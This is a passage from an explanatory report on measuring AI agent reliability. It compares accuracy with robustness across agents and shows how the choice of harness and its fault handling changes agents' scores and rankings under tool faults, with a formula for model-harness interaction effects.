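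They consider the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. They accept that this holds for a model with perfect accuracy but call the argument "practically vacuous", since current models make many errors on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests.

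The objection fails for robustness, even when a system's nominal score is perfect. An agent that passes every task while its tools work may still fail half of them when a tool becomes unavailable. The objection works only if "accuracy" includes accuracy under stress, and measuring that still requires testing the system under stress.

Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with the overall reliability score, so ranking the agents by accuracy would mostly reproduce their reliability ranking. Much of this correlation comes from predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results and has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. But the correlation between accuracy and robustness is only 0.31, although with so few agents the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

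Agents of similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. One agent with 50.3% accuracy kept 96% of it after rewording, while another with 52.8% kept 76%. That difference is probably too large to be noise alone, but it is one of the largest among 105 pairs, so retesting the two agents would probably give a smaller one. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 1.00 for robustness to tool faults.

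### Models and harnesses

All these scores are for a model running in a particular harness. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each set of tasks and warn that other harnesses could give different results. Three studies from 2026 suggest how much the choice of harness can matter.

*When Agents Fail* combined four models with four harnesses and ran each pairing on the same tasks. On 45 difficult software-repair tasks, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models.

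| | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

When moved from Codex CLI to OpenCode, DeepSeek lost 4 points and MiniMax gained 32. On tasks that require planning over a long context, however, MiniMax scored 87% with Codex CLI and 21% with OpenCode, so neither harness is better for MiniMax on every task.

The user's settings also matter. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a longer time limit improved the answers of the largest of three Qwen models. The two smaller models finished more often, but their answers were worse on average. The information given to the agent had a larger effect than model size on all three tasks where the two could be compared.

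These scores were measured without faults, so they show that nominal performance depends on the pairing, but the gap could still be the same for every pairing. Iannillo and colleagues tested this more directly by running two models in three harnesses, with and without faults. Faults lowered scores in the LangChain harness by 4.26 points out of 10. The drop was 0.93 points larger in the plan-and-execute harness from MCP-Bench (p = .048) and 0.84 points larger in OpenAI's Agents SDK (p = .074). Only the first difference is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so there is no reason to treat these two harnesses differently.

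The harnesses also handled failures differently. After a failed call, the MCP-Bench harness usually planned again with another tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools and answered. The MCP-Bench harness made more calls and so encountered more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain, which may explain its larger loss. The number of faults can't explain the loss in OpenAI's harness, which encountered only 1.8 per run.

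Iannillo and colleagues suggest that error handling in the harness matters more than model size. Their evidence is mostly that one harness effect was significant and the effect of model size was not. This is the same weak inference as comparing two gaps by their p-values. The interval for model size includes effects larger than those of the harnesses. They call the harness effect suggestive, and the same caution should apply to the comparison with model size.

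Sometimes the harness makes little difference. Mazumder and Lia tested a Gemini model both with direct tool calls and in a loop that alternates reasoning with action. The model handled 96 of 120 fault scenarios correctly in both setups, while the other three models handled between 77 and 105. By contrast, the standard ComtradeBench harness performed so much of the task that seven models produced identical files. How much a harness matters probably depends on how many decisions about errors it leaves to the model.

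A tester can measure this by running every model in every harness, with and without stress. *When Agents Fail* uses a formula to find pairings that finish their runs unusually often or rarely, and the same formula works for gaps:

$$I_{m,h}=\Delta_{m,h}-\bar\Delta_{m}-\bar\Delta_{h}+\bar\Delta$$

$\Delta_{m,h}$ is the gap for model $m$ in harness $h$, and the other terms are the average gaps for that model, for that harness and for all pairings. A positive value means that the pairing loses more performance under stress than the average gaps for its model and harness would predict.

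Such a test needs many tasks because, with two models and two harnesses, the tester has to compare the difference between the models' gaps in one harness with the difference in the other. If the four gaps are independent, this takes four times as many tasks as detecting a single gap of the same size. With 40 tasks, the tester could detect only a discrepancy of about 49 points or more. A tester who can use only one harness can still make a useful comparison, but the claim should name the harness and its retry settings, as in "with Codex CLI and two retries per call, model A lost 8 points fewer than model B".
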